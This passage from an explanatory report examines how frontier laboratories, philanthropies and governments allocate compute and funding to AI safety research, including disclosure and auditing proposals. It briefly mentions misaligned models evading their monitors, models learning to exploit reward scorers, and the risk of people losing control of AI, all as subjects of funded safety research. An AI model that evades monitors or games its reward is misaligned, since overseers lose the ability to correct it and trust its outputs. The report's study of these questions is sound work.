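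But commercial pressure favours capability research in the long run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic will host evaluators on its own initiative, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A safety team that asks for compute meant for capability research is therefore asking the company to give up some of what it believes it needs to survive.

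Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed its massive internal spending on compute for AI R&D among the reasons to doubt its commitment to safety. In thezvi's summary, Amodei replies that such spending is ordinary business that predates his call to slow the frontier, and that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He also lists sacrifices the company has made, such as waiting from February to June to make its Mythos-class models generally available. These are real sacrifices, but a delayed release doesn't show how much compute went to safety in the meantime.

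### OpenAI's pledge and the one-third proposal

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It set up a team for this work under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

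The fixed base made the pledge much smaller than it sounds. It covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI would have later. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and a fifth of that is 20,600. The same 20,600 would have been

- 5.3 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, and
- 1.2 percent at the end of 2025.

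"Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger. The pledge didn't specify whether the team would have a fifth of the chips for all four years or a total amount of processing to use over that time. OpenAI could therefore have defended quite different amounts as keeping its word. A pledge that outsiders can check would need to define the total, the period and the kind of work that counts.

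In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for AI developers to devote at least a third of their R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. This is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent of compute, because a budget includes salaries, and ethical use covers more than safety research. But if a laboratory spends more than about 71 percent of its R&D budget on compute and the rest on salaries, it can't reach a third without giving safety more than 6 percent of its compute, even if every researcher works on safety. For example, if compute takes 80 percent of the budget, 6 percent of that compute accounts for 4.8 percent of the budget and salaries add at most 20 percent, for a total of 24.8 percent.

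It is unclear whether safety researchers could make good use of a third of the compute. Many of their methods depend more on skilled people, who write specifications and read transcripts, than on chips. Extra compute would help more if AI systems could do much of the safety research.

### Drawing the line between safety and capability

All these targets depend on what counts as safety. Two proposals from November 2026 instead define what counts as capability work. The goal of both is pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models, and both would let a company keep using compute for work that doesn't contribute to capabilities.

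Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their compute and then move much of it away from capability research. They sort it into these categories:

- serving customers, with a separate count for any customer data that the company later trains on
- safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse
- capabilities R&D
- non-capabilities R&D, which has hardly any effect on capabilities
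- idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks that aren't running yet.

Capability compute is any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. It includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports these activities. The company's own inference, such as running evaluations or coding agents, therefore counts as capability or non-capability compute depending on its purpose.

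This test is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic's rule would presumably count a project as safety research if it contributed a lot to safety and a little to capabilities. Dean and Larsen would count the same project as capability research unless its contribution to capabilities was minimal. A laboratory could therefore report a lower safety share under their definition for the same work.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two conditions for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel their projects to avoid the limit, and experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given project. The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield allow exceptions so that companies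 can spend their remaining compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. Their exceptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", and they would drop either one if it proved too hard to judge.

They would also much rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they consider projects that use very little compute negligible. This makes sense for a limit on capability research, but the resulting numbers would be a poor guide to how much a company does for safety. They could leave out a valuable interpretability project because it used so little compute, and a valuable alignment project because it also made the model more useful.

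A team that trains a sparse autoencoder to find features related to deception is doing safety research under any of these definitions. Anthropic counts interpretability as safety, and training the autoencoder doesn't itself improve the model. The classification changes if the team uses the features to find out why a model's training run is going badly and the company then fixes that run. Google DeepMind's researchers already use such tools to debug strange behaviour in models, so it can be hard to tell a run's purpose from its code.

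Work on reward models is the hardest to classify. Suppose researchers fix the reward model from the previous section that prefers recipes containing chocolate. A language model trained with the corrected version is less likely to learn to exploit its scorer, which is a gain for safety, and it also writes better recipes. Under Anthropic's rule, this is capability work if it serves safety and capability equally. Under Dean and Larsen's, it is capability work if it noticeably improves the product, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives also favours that classification. Many alignment researchers would object, because getting a model to adopt the goals its developers intend is central to their field. But if a limit on capability compute exempted reward models, a company could classify much of its ordinary training research as reward-model work.

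Whether a dangerous-capability test, such as a trial cyberattack in a sandbox, counts as safety work depends on how the company uses the results. The test is safety work if the results go into a report on risks, but the same runs also help build a more capable model if the company uses the scores to choose between training methods or turns the tasks into reinforcement learning exercises. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether the output of internal inference feeds into training, which would make this case easier for an auditor to check than that of the reward model.

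### Disclosure and verification

Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have proposed a system they call verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any plan for slowing AI needs something like it, including plans that don't mention compute. Without such a system, a company could obey a rule on the chips that inspectors see and break it on the others.

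Dean and Larsen describe how a company could report the way it divides its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, owner, chip type and, depending on the job, the code, data or model involved. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and the company would publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

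The sample would catch large-scale mislabelling but not small amounts. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category really belongs to capability projects, the chance that at least one of 30 draws hits such a project is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

If it is only a fiftieth, the chance falls to 45 percent. The auditor also still has to recognise from the project's description that it is mislabelled.

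Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the method would be accurate enough to enforce a cap on capability research, which is a large category, but not to measure safety research, which might be smaller than the error. Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry legal liability, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures.

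On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of how a company might report its compute split. They compare it with a second split, in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities. The figures in both are invented and do not describe a real company.

| Use (illustrative shares of all compute) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D, plus customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
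| Serving customers, excluding that data | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points of compute that would leave capability work, 32 would go to customers and only 7 to non-capabilities research, though safety research would still have nearly three times as much compute as before. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration once AI improves itself) by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

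### Whether customers or capability research should pay

In Larsen and Dean's example, both customers and safety researchers gain from the cut in capability research. But a laboratory could also take compute for safety from its customers and leave capability research alone. The economist Li Gan compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The model describes one laboratory that divides its compute three ways:

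capability research + safety research + customers = 100 percent.

In the baseline of Gan's model, a frontier laboratory uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Gan assumed these shares and used Anthropic's disclosures as a rough check. The model covers the period from the first AI that can fully replace a programmer to one that outperforms the top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. It assumes some risk throughout that people permanently lose control of AI. This risk grows as AI becomes more capable and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates.

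More compute speeds up both kinds of research, with diminishing returns. The speed of capability research grows with the square root of its compute, so halving its share reduces the speed to 71 percent. The frontier then takes about 22 months instead of 18. The delay isn't longer because the laboratory's total compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that has fallen behind has more chips to work with later on. For a safety share s, in percent, the speed of safety learning relative to the baseline is

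½ + ½ × √(s / 5).

Half of the learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of compute to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking compute for safety research from customers gives them a worse service but does not delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level of capability. However, the laboratory also spends longer at each level, with some risk every month. Customers are also worse off, because they get better models later and wait longer for the half of the compute that capability research will no longer need once the frontier is finished.

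The last effect determines which option causes the smaller loss in the baseline. If customers can use all the compute that capability research gives up, their share jumps from 45 to 95 percent on completion, and they lose a lot from any delay. Safety compute should then come from customers. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because chips bought for training suit them poorly, they lose much less from a delay, and capability research should contribute as well. The answer changes when customers' share after completion is 63.5 percent, which means they can use a little over a third of the compute that capability research releases.

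This threshold rises when society is willing to give up more services for safety, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last. It also rises when capability research starts with a larger share of compute, because losing a percentage point from a large share hardly slows it. In the model, if capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything it releases. Gan points out that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that on those accounts capability research should give up compute.

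The margin behind that conclusion is thin. The 73 percent includes safety research and free access to Claude, neither of which is capability research. Free access accounts for up to 7 points under Tom's Hardware's limits, and safety for about 4 under the earlier estimate. Subtracting both leaves 62 percent, slightly below the point where the conclusion reverses. The true figure could well be higher, because 73 percent is a lower limit, but the 73 percent also includes some of the company's everyday use of Claude. The accounts alone are not enough to determine who should pay.

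The benefit of the extra safety compute depends on the assumed risks. Gan takes the main risk assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under rules that require safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough). To fit the model, Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months. If compute shares stay constant throughout, the customers' share falls from 45 to about 35 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to almost 15 percent. If the laboratory instead spends more of the safety compute early, when most of the danger that the knowledge could reduce is still ahead, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. With an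 assumed starting risk of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

Gan converts these probabilities into cumulative hazard, H, the total danger added up over the period:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second, so the hazard drops by nearly half in both. The assumed level of risk therefore doesn't affect which source requires the smaller sacrifice, because it scales the benefits of both equally. But it strongly affects whether the sacrifice is worth making. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, the same loss of services would reduce that chance by about half a percentage point.

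Gan also makes a generous assumption about how much safety research reduces the hazard. Gan chooses the value that gives the 12-month pause its assumed effect, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. No experiment supports a particular number. If extra compute helped safety researchers less than the formula assumes, slowing capability research would become relatively more attractive, because it gives safety researchers time as well as chips.

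The model also assumes that a regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the shares. Chip monitoring and cloud providers could reveal whether a job is training or inference, but not whether it serves safety. A company that recorded its reward-model research as safety would advance capabilities with compute that the regulator had reserved for safety. Gan finds that fixing the shares in advance has little downside as long as safety work doesn't advance capabilities. When it does, the regulator needs to know by how much before it can tell which division of compute is acceptable.

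## Who funds safety research outside the laboratories, and in what form

Researchers outside the frontier laboratories pay for chips, storage and staff with money from philanthropies, governments, companies and investors. Much of this support comes with limits on how they can spend it, so two grants of the same value can suit different research methods.

### What each form of support can buy

| Form | What it pays for | Main limit |
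|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Salaries, chips, storage, equipment, API fees | Ends on a fixed date |
| Cloud credits | Chips and storage rented from one provider | Can't pay staff |
| API credits | Queries to a developer's models | Usually no weights or activations |
| Time on a shared cluster | Chips and storage, sometimes with technical help | Applications, queues and the owner's rules |
| Fellowship with a compute allowance | One person's living costs and experiments | Usually lasts months, not years |
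| Equity investment | Whatever the company needs | The company has to earn a return |

A group that receives $100,000 in API credits could run an agent about 54,000 times at Kapoor and Stroebl's average of $1.84 per run. That is more than enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. But the group couldn't train a linear probe on the model's activations, because the API doesn't return them.

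With $100,000 in cloud credits, the group could study an open-weight model instead. At an assumed $10 per hour for a Rubin chip, it could run Kimi K3, which needs five chips, for 12 weeks. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the activations from one site in Gemma 2 9B would cost about $1,100 a month. Storing the 20 pebibytes that Google saved for Gemma Scope would cost $450,000 a month, which would use up the credits in about a week.

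Support can also go unused when it doesn't cover a small but necessary expense. A commenter on the undated forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* says that Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers AI chips for free but doesn't cover their other cloud charges. According to the commenter, many people can't pay those charges, which are under $500 a month, and so give up chip time worth over $50,000 a month. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a small cash grant can sometimes be worth more than a large donation of chip time.

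The post proposed a shared cluster for safety researchers, run independently of any university. Its author had found that research groups spent many hours managing a few servers each, and that university rules on hiring and pay made it hard to employ good engineers. The reader advised paying the uncovered cloud charges instead, because a cluster soon becomes obsolete. The author liked the idea but worried that Google could end its free programme at any time.

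A shared service also needs money for longer than most projects do. If a service depends on yearly grants and each renewal has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that it survives for four years is

0.8³ ≈ 51 percent.

Engineers have reason to look for other jobs before each funding decision, and researchers have reason to avoid building experiments on a service that might shut down. The National Deep Inference Fabric partly avoids this problem because its federal award covers four years.

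### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has supported a wide range of technical safety research. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants could request funding for a single expense, such as API fees or cloud computing, or to start a new organisation. The funder expected to decide faster on some expense-only grants.

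The call listed 21 research areas. The funder favoured eight, including tests of whether a misaligned model could evade its monitors, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high standard for proposals in three: conceptual work on AI risk, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and new model designs that are easier to interpret. Formal verification was not listed, although the funder was willing to support some work on unlisted topics.

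Coefficient Giving also accepts proposals for model evaluations and technical safety standards through a separate call on AI governance. Its technical safety staff initiate projects as well. *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a placement with the team published by the researcher training programme MATS, lists helping to found new organisations and building infrastructure for the field as part of the work. This kind of grantmaking suits shared tools and services better than waiting for applications does, because they may have many users but no single research project willing to pay for them.

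### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is unusual in letting applicants choose between money for compute and time on its own machines. The machines have fast networking and large-scale storage, and the storage makes them especially useful for interpretability. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call on trustworthy AI also offered API credits and help from software engineers. Projects could last one to three years, with budgets of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to over $5 million in the other.

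Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects one year at a time. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that later payments depend on progress and "are not assured". Schmidt Sciences can pay several years in advance for a postdoctoral researcher or another critical post if a law or university rule requires it. Companies can take part in a project but can't lead one.

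Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, such as administration and buildings, to 10 percent of a project's costs. A university that normally pays for its cluster out of these charges would have to budget the machine time as a direct cost instead, which Schmidt Sciences allows. It also lets grantees buy large equipment and keep it.

In a smaller pilot call with a May 2026 deadline, Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability research on deception in language models. It wanted tools that outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights. Research on better ways to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was eligible only if it also tested whether they helped researchers monitor or steer a model, so reconstructing activations more accurately was not enough. Schmidt Sciences might invest much more if the pilot went well.

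### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a group of governments, companies and philanthropies. When the project started in July 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic would provide compute. The UK government said AWS would contribute up to £5 million in cloud credits.

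The fund has since grown. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was roughly £450,000. If the projects shared the £5 million of AWS credits equally, each would get about £83,000, though a theoretical project may need none and an experimental one much more.

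The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designs a package of cash, credits and expert advice for each project. Universities, nonprofits, start-ups and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. According to its *How to apply*, AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. A team that rents £50,000 of chips in its first month therefore has to find the money elsewhere until AISI pays, which a university can usually manage more easily than a new nonprofit. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, and cloud credits reduce the problem because the team doesn't have to pay for the chips first.

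The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) announced that the programme would have a second round. AISI has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

### ARIA's changes of direction

ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build mathematical tools, develop AI systems that could use them, and apply the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA has since dropped or changed two of the three parts.

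ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the programme's AI systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why ARIA cancelled this part. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. He had already concluded that ARIA would probably not select any of the applicants. Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, moves the £18 million to the programme's mathematical tools in a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

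ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for uses such as energy networks and clinical trials, and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI, assuming that developers might not make the most dangerous systems openly available. ARIA writes on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that progress has disproved this assumption.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, has a budget of £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. A separate team would try to break into the software. The work runs in eight-week cycles, and a typical team has two to four people. ARIA expects teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for compute.

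A team that took part for the full 15 months would complete about eight cycles and could spend £1.6 million on compute, or 46 to 64 percent of its grant. Verification of this kind used to require mainly skilled labour, but ARIA now expects a small team to spend about as much on compute as on everything else. ARIA's compute allowance for one cycle is more than a hundred times what Asymptotic spent proving 1,325 theorems about short programs, so it could cover much harder proofs and many failed attempts.

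In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed the winning teams as unannounced. New teams can apply at any time, but ARIA reviews proposals quarterly and may make no awards in a given quarter. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so later applicants will have less time for their projects.

### Grants and fellowships from laboratories

Laboratories also support outside research, often through joint programmes. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Google DeepMind and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, joined ARIA and Schmidt Sciences in a 2026 call on the safety of large groups of AI agents. Under the terms in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, projects could last one or two years and cost up to $1 million, and companies couldn't lead them.

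A fellowship combines money with supervision. Anthropic has advertised an allowance of about $15,000 a month for each fellow's compute. At the assumed price of $10 per hour, this would run two Rubin chips continuously or, for 12 days a month, the five that Kimi K3 needs. That is enough for activation patching and probes, but it wouldn't cover storage for a set of SAEs on every layer of a large model. Fellows can still produce tools that others use for years, such as the circuit-tracer library.

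Smaller funders can help people who need only modest compute. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers grants of about $10,000 to over $300,000 for security technology, out of a yearly total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million. Companies can apply but must explain why they need a grant rather than an investment.

### Private investment

Some safety methods can attract investors because customers will pay for them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025, in which Anthropic took part, and a $150 million round in February 2026. It sells tools and research that help customers see what a model has learned and change its behaviour. Its investors are betting that developers will pay for this as they would for other debugging tools. The same tools can be used for safety work, but customers may care more about fixing a model's mistakes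 than about detecting deception.

Verification companies sell assurance that software or a calculation is correct. Harmonic, which develops AI for mathematics, raised $120 million in November 2025. Asymptotic checks blockchain software, and its customers have an obvious reason to pay for proofs because a bug can let thieves take users' money. A proof about a whole language model is harder to sell because nobody can yet produce one or write a good enough specification.

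The Alignment Project offers some applicants venture capital for commercial products alongside its research grants. Reviewers for the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call instead ask whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. If funders apply this test well, grants go to work that investors won't support, such as gathering evidence that a widely used model is unsafe. The test is hard to apply because the same sparse autoencoder might be a commercial debugging tool for one team and an unprofitable safety experiment for another.

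### The figures by method

The table lists some of the main sources of funding outside the laboratories' own research teams. The amounts are not directly comparable because some are programme totals, some are limits on a single project, and the figure for Accenture is only an expected amount.

| Method | Funder or recipient | Date | Amount | Compute terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Schmidt Sciences, deception pilot | May 2026 deadline | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Cash or the funder's machines |
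| Interpretability | Investors in Goodfire | April 2025 and February 2026 | $50 million and $150 million | Company decides |
| Formal verification | ARIA, whole programme | 2024 to 2027 | £59 million | Varies by call |
| Formal verification | ARIA, cybersecurity call (part of the £59 million) | May 2026 | £20 million | Up to £200,000 per team per cycle on average |
| Formal verification | Investors in Harmonic | November 2025 | $120 million | Company decides |
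| Auditing | Donors to METR | 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | Developers provide access to unreleased models |
| Auditing | Anthropic and Accenture | 2026 | At least $1 billion each expected over five years | Not itemised |
| Several methods | Open Philanthropy | 2025 | About $40 million | Cash for APIs and cloud computing |
| Several methods | UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | First round, 2025–26 | Over £27 million | Cash, cloud credits and API credits |
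| Several methods | Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI call | May 2026 deadline | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million, per project | Cash or the funder's machines; API credits |
| Multi-agent safety | Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | August 2026 deadline | Up to $1 million per project | Cash |

Interpretability, formal verification and auditing all have large backers, but of different kinds. Investors put $200 million into one interpretability company, while Schmidt Sciences offered at most $1 million per project in its interpretability pilot. Formal verification has the largest public programme, run by ARIA, though the programme now focuses mainly on securing software rather than proving things about neural networks. The largest sum for auditing comes from a developer and its paid auditor.

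### Public research computing

Governments also provide researchers with compute directly. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on public supercomputers and access to resources donated by companies. They apply with a description of their project, and reviewers decide who gets an allocation. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the pilot's initial themes. OpenAI offered the pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society.

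Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip is roughly as powerful as an H100, so the machine has about an eighth of the compute Anthropic was using for safety, according to the rough estimate in the previous section. Researchers in many fields share the machine. In Europe, the EuroHPC partnership allots supercomputer time through competitive calls for proposals, including some for start-ups and small companies.

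Safety researchers can compete for time on these machines, and the NAIRR pilot gave their subject some priority by naming it as a theme. That helps much less than reserving a fixed share of the machines would, because a safety project can still lose out to medical research, climate modelling or a commercial AI product.

Public computing budgets may also exclude the API fees that auditors pay to study models. Before the NAIRR pilot started, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an Oxford nonprofit, recommended that researchers be allowed to spend their allocations on API research. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) argued that this should apply even when another organisation hosts the model. They expected developers to keep their best models private, and pointed out that studying an existing model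 costs far less than training a new one.

Their example was a paper on anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. They assumed 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of 20 tokens each, at a price of $0.06 per thousand tokens:

10,000 × (20 + 20) × $0.06 / 1,000 = $24.

Training Google's PaLM, one of the strongest models of the time, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. Research through APIs has become more expensive since then because auditors now test agents on long tasks. At Kapoor and Stroebl's average price of $1.84 per run, 10,000 agent runs would cost $18,400. Few university groups can raise that much at short notice, which strengthens the case for publicly funding this research.

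Heim and Anderljung's prediction about private models was only partly right. Developers keep many of their best models closed, but open-weight models are now only a few months behind, so researchers can do more with ordinary chips than Heim and Anderljung expected. Public money spent on commercial APIs would go to the laboratories and, with current products, would mostly buy black-box access. Heim and Anderljung wanted the public platform to support fine-tuning and interpretability as well. They thought the hardest part would be persuading companies to put their models on it, and suggested paying developers for access.

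They also proposed stricter reviews for projects that use more compute, because more compute tends to produce more capable and potentially more dangerous models. Most safety projects would pass these reviews easily, since they use far less compute than it takes to train a frontier model.

### Whether funders choose methods by their compute cost

ARIA states most clearly that cost affects its choice of method. In its cybersecurity call, it writes that formal methods have historically been too slow, expensive and dependent on experts to be widely used, and that AI is changing this. The expense it describes is mostly labour. ARIA is backing formal verification because compute can now replace some of that labour, so the method's growing use of compute is a reason to fund it.

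One of Open Philanthropy's favourite research areas was estimating the probability of rare bad behaviour from a model's internals, including behaviour too rare to detect by random sampling. Part of the appeal of this white-box method is that it could avoid the millions of dollars in test runs that sampling can require, though Open Philanthropy did not mention that cost.

There is less evidence that funders reject methods because they need a lot of compute. Schmidt Sciences excluded from its pilot some research on SAEs, which are among the most compute-intensive interpretability tools. But its stated reason was that interpretability has to help with monitoring or steering, and it offered applicants the use of its own machines. Open Philanthropy also wanted alternatives to SAEs, saying that researchers were already studying SAEs more than any other approach. Both funders preferred other work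 to some compute-intensive research, but nothing shows that compute needs were the reason.

Open Philanthropy's three high-bar areas don't fit a cost explanation either. Conceptual research needs hardly any compute, and a new approach to alignment could start with none. The work on interpretable model designs would need more, since the funder wanted applicants to aim for at least the level of Pythia, a family of small open models. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which takes

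6 × 12 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10²² FLOP.

This is only about a third of the total for Gemma Scope. The funder's simpler explanation for its list as a whole was that it leaned towards areas its grant evaluators knew well.

Grant limits can still exclude a method without anyone deciding to reject it. The 110 petabytes that Google stored for Gemma Scope 2 would cost about $2.2 million a month at the assumed price. A $1 million grant would pay for two weeks of storage and leave nothing for chips or salaries. A researcher who knows this will probably propose a smaller project, so the funder may never receive an application to reject. AISI considers compute needs when it decides on funding, but it doesn't say whether large needs count against an applicant. It also offers credits specifically for experiments that most academics couldn't afford.

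Researchers would need rejected applications, with their budgets and reviews, to separate cost from other reasons. Even those would not cover projects that people never proposed.

### The risk in laboratory money and credits

Money from a laboratory can influence research before a project starts. The joint call on groups of AI agents drew on three papers, including one from Google DeepMind, which was also a funder. A laboratory's researchers may well know which problems matter, but they are less likely to suggest questions that could embarrass their employer, and applicants have a reason to choose topics the funder already likes. The terms of the call also let each funder attach further conditions to the projects it supports.

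In the Alignment Project, AISI acts as an intermediary between the laboratories and the researchers. A panel assesses the final applications, and the staff who helped applicants write them don't sit on it. But each funder may also score applications by its own criteria, and the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board. OpenAI has said its contribution lets the project support more applications that have already passed review, and doesn't influence the selection. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has blocked a proposal. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, so the fund could continue without it, but would support fewer projects.

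Credits make researchers more directly dependent on the funder than cash does. A researcher can use a cash grant from OpenAI to test Claude, or to rent chips for an open-weight model. API credits from OpenAI pay only for OpenAI's models, on its terms, and the company can see the queries. If it withdraws the credits after a critical paper, the researcher may not be able to repeat the experiment. AWS credits are less of a concern because they can pay for work on many models, although Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

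Laboratories can reasonably argue that outside researchers who refuse their support would have fewer chips and less access, and that only the laboratories can provide their closed models. A pooled fund could distribute the laboratories' money to researchers without letting the donors score proposals or add conditions. Anthropic has said it would prefer such a fund for independent evaluators. Researchers who study closed models would still need the developer's permission.

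## Whether resource needs put safety methods at a disadvantage

The complaint that safety research is at a disadvantage in compute can mean several things:

- Safety research gets less compute than capability research.
- An extra chip would do more good in safety research than in capability research.
- Existing chips and software favour some safety methods over better ones.

Anthropic estimated that safety used 6 percent of its research compute in one week. This supports only the claim that safety gets less compute than other research, and its share could be small because safety researchers need little. A large share wouldn't rule out a disadvantage either, since a laboratory could give safety half its chips and still find that the best safety method ran badly on them.

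### The value of an extra chip

When safety research has a small share of compute, moving a chip to it from capability research increases safety compute by a larger proportion than it reduces capability compute. Suppose a laboratory raises safety's share of its research compute from 6 to 7 percent and lowers capability's share from 94 to 93 percent. Safety researchers now have 17 percent more compute, and capability researchers have 1 percent less. If the speed of each kind of research grows with its compute to the power of 0.45, a value some analysts use for capability research, safety research becomes 7 percent faster and capability research 0.5 percent slower.

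The exponent for safety research could be much lower, and no one seems to have measured it. If it were 0.1, the same move would speed up safety research by only 1.6 percent. For a team that already has all the chips it can use, the exponent is zero, so the extra compute would not speed up its work.

Even if the exponent were measured, someone would have to decide how much of a slowdown in capability research to accept in exchange for faster safety research. People who want to slow down AI would count the 0.5 percent slowdown as a second benefit, while a company competing for customers would count it as a loss.

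### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Its main example is deep neural networks. Researchers first described backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how each weight should change, in 1963. But ordinary processors were badly suited to the matrix multiplication that networks need, because they handled one instruction at a time and lost time fetching numbers from memory. Four decades passed before researchers began training networks on GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

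Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this is partly why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

Today's AI chips are designed around neural networks, which makes other approaches more expensive to pursue. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. By Hooker's figures, a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and made economic sense only if it stayed in use for more than three years. Chip designers therefore concentrate on operations that already have commercial customers and have little reason to support unusual ideas.

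Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A safety method that runs badly on AI chips hasn't necessarily lost a hardware lottery, because it might have failed on any machine. Deep networks were eventually tested on different hardware when GPUs arrived.

### How well the three methods fit existing machines

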